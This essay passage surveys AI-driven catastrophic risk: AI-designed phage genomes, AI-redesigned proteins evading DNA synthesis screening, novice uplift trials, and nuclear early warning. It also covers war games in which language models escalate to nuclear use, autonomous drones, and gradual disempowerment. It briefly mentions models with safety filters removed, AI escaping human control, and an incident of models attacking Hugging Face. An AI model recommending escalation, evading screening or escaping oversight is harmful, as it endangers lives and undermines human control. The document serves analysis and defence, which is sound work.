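Genomes are much harder to design than small molecules, because a single wrong change can stop a virus from working. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) reported the first complete genomes designed by AI. The genomes were for bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers, most of them at Stanford University and the nonprofit Arc Institute, used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2. These predict the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as a chatbot's underlying model predicts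 the next word.

The researchers' template was ΦX174, a well-studied phage with 11 genes that infects harmless laboratory bacteria. After training the models further on its natural relatives, they generated thousands of candidate genomes, filtered them by computer and had nearly 300 synthesised. Sixteen produced working phages. A mixture of these overcame two strains of bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174, while a mixture of natural relatives failed against both.

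The designs worked best when they closely resembled natural genomes. Of the tested genomes with up to 25 protein-altering mutations relative to the nearest natural genome, three out of five worked. Of those with between 50 and 75, two out of 14 did. Most of the failures had well over a hundred. The models could therefore produce new variants of a known virus, which is far less than inventing a virus with properties never found together in nature. The experiment also depended on people. For example, none of six standard programs could find all of ΦX174's genes, so the team wrote its own.

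The Evo developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data. King and colleagues pointed to earlier tests in which the pretrained Evo 2 could not design such viruses. The public health researchers Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke replied that someone could partly undo this safeguard by training the model on the missing data. According to Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, how easy that would be and how much ability it would restore were "open questions".

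A design on a computer is harmless until someone turns it into DNA, and most laboratories buy DNA from specialist companies. Many of these companies screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could disguise a dangerous protein by changing its sequence while keeping its shape. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, they generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and thousands got past the screening software. The team then worked with the software's makers on a fix, and GlobalSpec reported that the updated tools caught 97% of the variants most likely to be dangerous.

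All of this work was done on computers, and a protein with the right shape may still not work. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to keep a protein working while hiding it from the updated software. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cite that result in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* and report a harder test of their own, in which they cut 5,505 redesigned proteins into about 700,000 short pieces. Two of the four updated tools performed well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than the old ones.

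For now, the defence has kept up with the design tools. Wittmann and colleagues do not expect this to last, because software that looks for similarities to known proteins will fail once AI can design working proteins that have none. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* similarly forecasts that screening may keep pandemic agents out of most people's hands for many years, while protein design gradually makes screening less effective.

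### How far general models help

Two studies published in February 2026 seem to give opposite answers on whether language models help novices with biology. In the first, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology a range of hard problems to solve on a computer. Some had only the internet, and others could also use several leading language models. Access to the models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, raising accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so many participants were getting less out of the models than they could have.

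In the second study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and language models with their biological safety filters turned off. Participants spent eight weeks working without human help on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

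So few people succeeded that, if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The researchers therefore pooled the results from all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. Experts and skilled forecasters had overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help, predicting that 27% would complete the core tasks with AI and 12% without it.

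The two results are compatible, since answering a question about an experiment is easier than doing it. Better chatbots would help if bad advice held back the novices in the trial, but not much if the obstacle was manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong. They also found that models had become more accurate by 2026. The trial's reassuring result is therefore a poor guide to current systems, although we cannot tell from the transcripts how many more people would have succeeded with good advice.

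Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills. One result from the trial supports them, as more than half of the participants without AI learned to keep human cells alive, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge. However, participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they never had to combine the steps into a complete project. An attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials and carry out the whole project, probably in secret.

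Trained biologists may gain more than novices, because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. There is less controlled evidence about biologists, but Zhang and colleagues report that one leading model had already outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for risky biological research (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Anthropic blocked the conversations voluntarily, and Gounder complained that no law had required it to.

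Companies' own tests have led to some safeguards. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 gave novices notable help in planning how to acquire biological weapons. This contributed to the company's decision in May 2025 to release the model under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections that includes filters for dangerous biological requests. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. This result is better evidence about the older models than about the newer filters, because only 11% of participants used Opus 4 and a multiple-choice question about virology may not look like a request for a weapon. Filters also protect only models that stay on a company's servers, since anyone who downloads a model can remove them.

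Governments have concentrated on screening DNA orders. Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have all put forward guidance or legislation, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. Opinion is divided on whether these measures are enough. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a Japanese article on AI-designed weapons, reports that quite a few scientists consider the existing measures sufficient.

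### From a design to a pandemic

An attack has to get through several stages, and AI does not help equally with all of them.

| Stage | Specialised models | General models |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | No help | May encourage people who thought the task was beyond them |
| Design | Most help, especially for a pathogen worse than natural ones | Explain known biology and operate the design software |
| Production | Little direct help, though better designs need fewer attempts | Advise on procedures and mistakes; may instruct laboratory robots |
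| Release | Little help | Help with planning |
| Spread | May affect how far a pathogen spreads; also help to design treatments and tests | Little help to an attacker after release; may help health authorities to respond |

Lack of intent is the strongest protection on this list. Very few people want to start a pandemic, and most governments have little use for a weapon that would infect their own citizens. Sandbrink noted that the United States left biological weapons out of its war plans in the 1960s, partly because they might harm friendly troops. But this protection depends on the motives of a few people, and it weakens as more people become able to carry out an attack. If one person in ten million would start a pandemic given the means, 10,000 people who have mastered a technique would probably include no such person, while 100 million people who could use one would include about ten.

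Most of the reassuring evidence concerns production. The phage designers needed a skilled team to get 16 working viruses from nearly 300 designs, and most of the novices in the laboratory trial did not finish. An attacker cannot test a human pathogen as freely as a laboratory can test a phage, so uncertainty about whether a new design works is a bigger obstacle to making a weapon than it was to making the phages.

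### Why a terrible pandemic might not be existential

Even a successful attack with an exceptionally deadly pathogen would usually leave survivors. If it killed 99% of the world's 8.2 billion people, 82 million would remain, about the population of Germany. If it killed 99.9%, there would still be roughly as many people as when farming began. It is uncertain whether so few could rebuild, because they would inherit books and tools but lose most of the specialists who kept modern industry going. Historical losses were much smaller. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, and European societies recovered.

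Epidemics also tend to slow as people react to them. An outbreak grows only while each case causes more than one other on average. If each case would normally infect five people, cutting contact by more than 80% makes the outbreak shrink, and a very deadly disease would give people a strong reason to do that. Some people would already be isolated on remote islands, at research stations or on ships, and a pathogen cannot search for them or plan a way around a closed harbour.

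Sandbrink's trade-off matters less to the risk of extinction than it seems to. Smallpox killed about three in ten of those it infected and still spread for centuries, so natural pathogens can be both deadly and contagious without threatening the species. To end humanity, a designed pathogen would have to be far more lethal than smallpox, reach nearly everyone before they could isolate themselves, and defeat vaccines and treatments that people would be developing with AI. Researchers already used protein models in that work during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). No published experiment shows that a design tool can produce such a pathogen, and the phage results suggest that current models become unreliable long before their designs differ that much from natural pathogens.

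Repeated attacks would be more dangerous than a single release, because the attacker could respond to defences and go after the survivors. A state or a cult would find this difficult while its own members were dying. An AI system that had escaped human control would not have that problem, so the clearest way for an engineered pandemic to cause extinction involves an AI with general abilities.

### Who needs which model

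Specialised models are already useful to experts without help from a general one. The people who designed the phages and the toxic molecules knew what to ask for and how to judge the results. A state weapons programme also has such people and could use the same kind of software. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that one analysis counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years together.

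A genome model on its own gives a novice only genetic sequences. The novice would still need to choose a template, write filtering software, interpret failed experiments and obtain the materials. A general-purpose model can help with each of these tasks, and a user can connect it to the design tool and to laboratory equipment, as in the enzyme example. Sandbrink expected this combination to make the most harmful capabilities available to more people. He also thought that language models trained further on biological data might become the best design tools themselves, which would erase the distinction between specialised and general models.

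AI may make the most difference to small groups with some training, such as a few biology graduates, who can already do the laboratory work but not the design. A general model would supply the missing expertise without needing to be AGI. The models in these studies were general-purpose commercial products. A biological catastrophe therefore does not depend on AGI, and specialised models could help experts who wanted to cause one, even without a general model. An existential catastrophe is much less certain, and seems to need either a design breakthrough that nobody has demonstrated or an attacker who could keep going after the first outbreak.

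## Military AI and nuclear war

Governments have had thousands of nuclear warheads for decades, so military AI could contribute to a catastrophe without any breakthrough in weapon design, by making their use more likely. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, examined this danger for existing and near-term AI, leaving AGI aside. They were most worried about AI in and around nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, communications and procedures that states use to detect attacks and order nuclear use. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, also called the use of AI in this area the most serious long-term risk.

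A nuclear war would easily count as a global catastrophe, which Maas and his co-authors define as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years. They cite a 1962 American war plan that would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries alone. Smoke from burning cities might also block sunlight and ruin harvests. By one estimate, even 100 bombs could put two billion people at risk of starvation, though scientists dispute the climate models. A nuclear war is less clearly an existential risk. Some analysts expect humanity to survive even if more than 90% of people died, while others think the survivors might decline slowly or never rebuild.

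AI's contribution to existential risk by this route is roughly

added risk per year = p × r × q

where p is the yearly chance of nuclear war without AI, r is the proportion by which AI raises it, and q is the chance that humanity never recovers. If p is 1%, r is 20% and q is 2%, AI adds a risk of 1 in 25,000 each year, or about 1 in 500 over half a century. Nobody knows the real values. But the calculation shows why two people can agree that military AI makes nuclear war much more likely and still disagree about extinction, since they may have very different values of q in mind.

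### False warning and the 1983 alarm

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Relations with Washington were very bad, partly because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, though he could not launch anything himself. He told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

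Petrov had information that the computer did not use. He expected a country starting a nuclear war to fire hundreds of missiles at once, not five. He did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later said he had been far from certain that the alarm was false.

Some invented numbers show why his reasoning was sound. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, the satellites would detect a real attack 99% of the time, and they gave a false alarm one night in a thousand. The odds that an alarm was real would then be

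(1 / 100,000) × (0.99 / 0.001) ≈ 1 / 100

Even a good detector's alarms are usually false when real attacks are so rare. If one real attack in 100 would begin with only five missiles, but half of all false alarms would look that small, then detecting only five missiles lowers the odds that the attack is real by another factor of 50, to about 1 in 5,000.

The effect of automation would have depended on which part of the process it replaced. A machine that launched missiles whenever the satellites reported an attack with high confidence would have started a war. If a machine had only passed the warning up the chain of command, Soviet leaders would have had a few minutes to decide what to do, without Petrov to tell them the warning was false. The Soviet Union later deployed a partly automatic system, Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. When switched on in a crisis, it could launch the country's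 missiles if its sensors detected signs of a nuclear attack and it had lost contact with the Kremlin, though a few human operators remained involved. The 1983 alarm would not have met these conditions, because contact with the Kremlin had not been lost.

Better software might have prevented the alarm. A modern program could learn to recognise reflections from clouds, compare satellite data with radar and take account of the number of missiles. But its developers would have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on, and the next false alarm might have a cause they had not anticipated. A more accurate system would also be harder to overrule, because an officer who has often seen it give the right answer may trust it even when it is wrong, a tendency known as *automation bias*.

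Nuclear specialists still worry about this combination. In a 2026 survey of national security professionals (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, *AI and the Future of National Security*), 42 people answered questions on nuclear weapons. 62% of them put mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations among their top three risks, and the same share chose automation bias under time pressure. AI can also create false evidence outside the warning system. In July 2026 Google briefly offered a tool for making fake satellite images, and within a day people were circulating pictures that appeared to show fires at Iran's main oil terminal. A nuclear power would normally check such a picture against its own satellites, but its public and its allies might react first.

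False warning does not require general intelligence. The Soviet system of 1983 did not even use machine learning.

### Less time to decide

A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take less than 15 minutes. After officers detect and assess the launch, the president may have only a few minutes to decide how to respond.

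AI could shorten this time further by speeding up the fighting that comes before it. If one side uses software to find targets and assign weapons in seconds, the other side will be under pressure to automate its own response. In 2016, Stephen Smith worried about the same race for speed in financial trading. A commander who expects to lose radars and communications within minutes has a reason to use them before they are gone. Maas and colleagues point out that a government only has to *believe* its rival has such systems to feel this pressure, so AI could increase the pressure before anyone had deployed it.

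The same technology could give leaders more time. If software cut the time to assess a warning from eight minutes to two, a president would gain six minutes to call the other side or wait for radar data. The government's procedures would determine whether the president used those minutes to deliberate or launched sooner.

Hacking creates a similar problem because some satellites and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A country that detects an intruder in them may think an attack on its nuclear forces has begun. Maas and colleagues also consider *catalytic escalation*, in which a third party provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other. General-purpose models have made this more plausible, because the best can now take over a hardened simulated network for a few hundred dollars. Narrow software can speed up a battle or jam a radar, but a general model would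 help a small group without its own hackers.

### Threats to hidden nuclear forces

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side expecting the other to be able to retaliate after an attack. Countries therefore hide missiles on submarines and move them around on trucks. AI could weaken this protection by finding launchers in satellite images or by picking out a submarine's faint sound from the noise of the sea. Both are classification tasks that a narrow system can do.

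To destroy all of a country's mobile missile launchers, an attacker would need to be extraordinarily good at finding and hitting them. Suppose a country has 50 launchers, and its enemy can find and destroy each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. On average five would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. At a probability of 0.99, that chance would rise to about 60%, leaving a 40% chance that at least one launcher could still fire at the attacker's cities. The attacker would also have to find all 50 at nearly the same time, before any of them moved.

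Another obstacle, according to Maas and colleagues, is that there are few reliable images of real launchers to train a system on. The defender can also use decoys and camouflage. AI that makes a disarming strike safe for the attacker therefore seems some way off.

The fear of such a strike could be dangerous much sooner. A government that doubts its launchers would survive may plan to fire as soon as it receives a warning, or let local commanders fire without further orders. Both policies make a false alarm more dangerous. Some of the professionals surveyed in 2026 worried most about smaller nuclear states, which might build an AI version of Dead Hand because they could not absorb a first strike.

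### Advice that favours escalation

Several countries already use AI to support decisions in military operations, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence*. Even when a system only gives advice, the person making the decision may follow that advice without much thought, especially in a hurry. If the advice consistently favours stronger action, a series of these decisions could lead to war. Researchers have used war games to find out what language models recommend.

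*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. Copies of the same model controlled eight fictional countries, which dealt with one another for 14 simulated days. Each day, a model could choose up to three of 27 actions, from trade talks to a full nuclear attack, and send messages to the others. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, one of which began peacefully, and ran each combination ten times. They did not tell the models that the countries were imaginary.

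All five models escalated to some degree, sometimes very suddenly, and built up their armed forces even in the peaceful scenario. Nuclear attacks were rare among the four models that had received safety training. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one, and the highest rate, for GPT-3.5, was 0.21% of actions. A version of GPT-4 that had only been pretrained chose nuclear attacks about 7% of the time. One explanation it generated was, "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues called the study a proof of concept and suggested that models might have learned to favour escalation from scholarship on international relations, which focuses more on how wars escalate than on how they stop.

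Those models are now several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) used a more demanding game to test GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing any nuclear-level action with a more extreme one.

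Payne ran 21 games. In 95% of them, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and in 76%, at least one side threatened to strike the enemy's homeland. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule had escalated a less extreme choice.

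Deadlines also changed behaviour. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its matches against other models. With one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight matches. A test without time pressure could therefore have made it seem safer than it was.

The 95% figure does not predict how often a real crisis would turn nuclear. Under Payne's rules, the side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the gap in aggression, and a large enough lead ended the game. The models had access to the results of earlier turns, so they could learn that escalation gained territory. A player who wanted to win should therefore have escalated. Real leaders who escalate can lose their cities, families and countries, but the models risked no comparable loss.

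Payne also told the models what kind of leader they were playing. One leader was unpredictable and had a high tolerance for risk, and some scenarios stressed that the opportunity might not come again. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. He did not have people play the same game, although he cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He ran only 21 games, and companies have since released stronger models.

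Payne was concerned with the advice and analysis from LLMs that leaders might rely on in a crisis. He wrote that "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions." The games are useful evidence that a model's restraint can depend on how someone describes the problem. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model advising a real government would favor restraint, because the government's staff would write very different instructions.

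AI can give escalatory advice without being AGI. The models in both experiments were general-purpose, but older research that Rivera and colleagues cite found that, long before language models existed, heavily computerised war games were more likely to end in nuclear use. A narrow program could give bad advice simply because it counts destroyed targets and ignores grief, reputation and fear.

### Mass autonomous weapons

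Lethal autonomous weapons worry the public more than early-warning software does, and they can kill people more directly. Some already exist. In 2021 a UN report suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating soldiers in Libya without human control. These weapons don't require AGI, because recognising a person and flying towards them are narrow abilities.

A small armed drone might cost as little as $100, according to an estimate by Anthony Aguirre that Maas and colleagues discuss. If half the drones reached their targets and delivery doubled the cost, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and $40 million. At the same rate, killing a million people, enough to count as a global catastrophe, would cost $400 million, which many governments could afford.

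In 2023, Maas and colleagues doubted that production could reach this scale soon, citing a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy only about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. That argument is weaker now, since Ukraine alone made more than a million drones in 2024. People still pilot most such drones, but the factories now exist. Their comparison with other weapons is more convincing. A state that wants to kill a million people can already do so with nuclear weapons, and would gain little from launching two million small drones.

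Causing human extinction with drones would be harder. Extending Aguirre's figures to all 8.2 billion people gives more than 16 billion drones and a cost of $3.3 trillion, which is more than the world spent on its armed forces in 2024. The drones would also have to find people in cellars, forests and submarines, on batteries that last less than an hour, and they do not copy themselves as pathogens do. Alexey Turchin, whom Maas and colleagues cite, thought swarms were unlikely ever to become an existential risk by themselves, though they might contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a long world war. Swarms could also make it easier for a small group to commit genocide or hold on to power, because the group would depend less on soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders.

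### What national security professionals expected in 2026

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed the people who would have to manage these dangers. Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, 111 of the 350 people it invited completed the survey. The institute found participants through professional contacts and suggestions from other participants, and offered each $150. Of those who responded, 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years, and they included retired generals and former under secretaries. The Forecasting Research Institute helped prepare the questions.

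The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and was a partner in it. It also published the Statement on Superintelligence, so it has a strong interest in results that show alarm. The Institute for Security and Technology says its supporters do not determine its conclusions. Recruitment probably matters more than this support. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that they may have attracted people who already considered AI an important policy issue, and 93% of participants had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The results therefore describe an experienced and interested group rather than the whole national security profession.

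The median participant expected "AGI-like" systems, with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, by 2032, and 80% of participants expected them by 2035. The median forecast for the change from AGI to superintelligence was 2038, though 20 participants said it would never happen.

Participants also estimated the probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release, instead said that 33% of participants *expected* loss of control, which is a different claim. The survey closed less than a week before OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so the answers do not reflect that incident.

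Only 26% of participants gave a probability of 10% or more to an AI catastrophe that killed over 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance of extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%. Many therefore seem to think that people could survive losing control of AI, or had a milder, reversible loss of control in mind. Even so, of the 56 people who estimated both the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk society should accept, 61% put the risk at or above the acceptable level. This group was small because many participants would not name an acceptable level.

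Nearly all respondents (96%) said that a human should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% said that AI should not run nuclear command and control autonomously. A smaller majority, 56%, wanted to prohibit lethal weapons that act without human authorisation.

In another question, participants could choose whether the country should prioritise narrow or general-purpose AI systems, each with low or high autonomy.

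| | Narrow purpose | General purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | 22% | 28% |
| High autonomy | 28% | 10% |

The participants were fairly comfortable with generality or autonomy alone, but few wanted to prioritise both. This is close to Aguirre's view that the danger lies in the combination.

These professionals expected AGI within a decade and took loss of control seriously, so they would probably have rejected JASON's 2017 view that fears of an existential threat were uninformed. They were closer to JASON's advice to invest only modestly in AGI, since only a tenth of them wanted to prioritise general and highly autonomous systems. But JASON gave that advice because it saw little progress in AGI, while many of the 2026 participants feared that progress was too fast.

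Their concerns also extended well beyond AGI. When they ranked threats to US national security, 72% put deliberate misuse of AI by adversaries in their top three, and 39% included people gradually ceding decisions to machines. The most common military worry was that AI would make operations too fast for commanders to control. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because JASON's members were mostly university scientists, while more than half of the 2026 participants specialised in technology or technology policy.

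### US policy and the dispute with Anthropic

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to review some weapons before development and again before use. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon, without approving each target.

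In 2026 the government began to loosen its approach. The Pentagon's January AI strategy stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In a June memorandum, the president told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 and to adopt leading commercial models faster.

By then this policy had led to a public dispute with Anthropic, whose model Claude the armed forces were using on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and negotiations broke down in February. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, objected to the weapons on technical grounds, saying that the best AI systems were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and would endanger both soldiers and civilians.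 But he said such weapons might eventually prove important for national defence.

The Pentagon argued that the law and the armed forces, not a supplier, should determine how to use equipment the government had bought. This is a serious argument, because a company that can withdraw its consent during a war has power nobody elected it to hold. But it does not address the point about reliability. Language models still make confident mistakes, and an enemy would try to cause them.

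On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that would keep it out of defence work. Anthropic sued in March. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked both, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public stance. On April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under another law while it considered the company's challenge. After these rulings, Anthropic remained excluded from Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies while the cases continued.

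The dispute also weakens JASON's separation of weapons from AGI research. The company arguing with the Pentagon over weapons aimed to build AGI, and office workers used the same product to write emails.

Members of Congress responded with several bills that would write limits like Anthropic's into law. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved the narrowest provision, which would bar AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

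Such a rule would prevent an automatic launch, but it would do little about the other nuclear dangers. Human leaders would also have made the final decision in 1983. They never had to, because an officer further down the chain doubted the computer's report. A law about the launch decision would still allow a government to automate that officer's job.

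## Gradual loss of human influence

Replacing a duty officer with software removes one person's judgment from one decision. Some researchers have asked what would happen if such replacements and the everyday harms of present AI accumulated across a society. In their scenarios, no machine seizes control, and the danger seems at first to have little to do with AGI research.

### Risk factors

A *risk factor* is a situation that would not destroy humanity's future by itself but makes another disaster more likely to do so or leaves people less able to respond. The philosopher Toby Ord discussed the idea in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. The usual example is a great-power war, which humanity might survive but which would give governments reasons to develop and use worse weapons. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applies the idea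 to AI, arguing that harms such as disinformation and mass surveillance could increase existential risk from other sources "even in the absence of artificial general intelligence".

One of their causal chains connects social media to pandemics:

1. A platform earns money from advertising, so its developers train a recommendation algorithm to keep people on the site.
2. The algorithm favours posts that make people angry or confirm what they already believe, which helps false claims about diseases and vaccines to spread.
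3. Some people who believe these claims refuse vaccines or ignore quarantine.
4. The disease infects more people than it otherwise would.

Even a modest effect at the third step could change the outcome. Take again a disease in which each case would normally infect five people, and suppose a vaccine prevents infection completely. If 85% of people take the vaccine, each case infects 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 others and the outbreak dies out. If false claims reduce uptake to 70%, each case infects 1.5 others and the outbreak grows.

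This chain does not need general intelligence, since recommendation algorithms are narrow. But it ends in a pandemic, which humanity would probably survive. If the chance of a pandemic ending civilisation this century were 1 in 10,000, and misinformation raised it by half, AI would add a risk of 1 in 20,000. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wanted to show that such paths exist, and did not estimate how large the risks were or subtract the benefits of AI, such as faster vaccine design.

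They thought relations between countries deserved particular attention because international tension could worsen five of the six sources of risk they considered, including AGI itself. Countries or companies in an AI race may neglect safety and still be neglecting it when one of them builds AGI. Present-day AI starts this sequence of events, but the catastrophe still requires AGI.

Surveillance could lead to an existential catastrophe more directly, by helping to create a stable, worldwide dictatorship. Face recognition is narrow AI, and by 2019 both democracies and autocracies were using AI surveillance. But making a dictatorship permanent is much harder than making it repressive. Dictatorships can end when the leader dies, when soldiers refuse orders or when a rival country wins a war, and cameras don't prevent any of these. To last forever, a regime would probably need machines that could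 replace its soldiers and officials.

### Small disruptions and a final shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished two kinds of path to catastrophe. A *decisive* risk is the possibility of one abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An *accumulative* risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compared this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

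Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

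Kasirzadeh left simulations of this process to future research, but a toy model can show how it might work. Let D be the damage to society, from 0 (everything works) to 1 (nothing does). New disruptions add an amount d each year. Repairs increase with the amount of damage to fix, but also with the part of society that still works, because someone has to do the repairs:

change in D per year = d − rD(1 − D)

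If r is 0.4 and d is 0.064, damage settles at 0.2, and society recovers from any shock that leaves damage below 0.8. If d rises by half, to 0.096, damage settles at 0.4, and society recovers only if a shock leaves damage below 0.6. The shock needed to cause a collapse has fallen from 0.6 to 0.2, even though society still looks stable. If d goes above 0.1, repairs can never keep up, and society collapses without any shock.

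Such a collapse might not be permanent, because most of the AI systems causing the disruptions stop when the electricity fails. In the model, if d falls to zero, damage begins to decline again, provided some part of society still works.

Kasirzadeh considered the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replied that the modern world is so interconnected that a local failure can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This explains why a collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent. COVID-19 disrupted almost every country, and most economies recovered within a few years. The damage would be irreversible only if something prevented rebuilding, such as a nuclear war or engineered pandemic during the collapse.

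Her hypothesis does not require any of the AI systems to be general, and narrow software for trading, surveillance and recommendations could cause some of the disruptions. But in the 2040 scenario, AI systems also maintain and improve themselves, which is one reason so few new jobs appear, and networks of hacked devices can act as agents to some extent. Those details fit general-purpose models better than narrow tools, although they do not require AGI.

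### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose influence without a collapse or an AI that seeks power. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A reason that is easier to overlook is that these institutions have always depended on human work and thought.

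Companies pay wages because they need workers, and what those workers buy influences what companies make. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, people lose both their wages and that influence. Competition makes it difficult for companies to refuse to use AI. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that lets AI make faster decisions, even if the owners of both would prefer to keep people in charge.

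Governments also need people to pay taxes, work in offices and serve as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compared a state that lived on taxes from AI companies to *rentier states*, which get most of their income from resources such as oil and therefore have less reason to consider what their citizens want. If a state funded by AI also had automated police, it could ignore protests more safely.

Culture has depended on people too, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it would usually die out with them. If AI systems produced most books, films and conversation, harmful beliefs could spread without that limit. The three changes could also reinforce one another. Companies with few workers could lobby for laws that suited them, while AI-made culture led people to see human decisions as inefficient. By the time people wanted to reverse this, they might have lost the money and political influence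 to do so.

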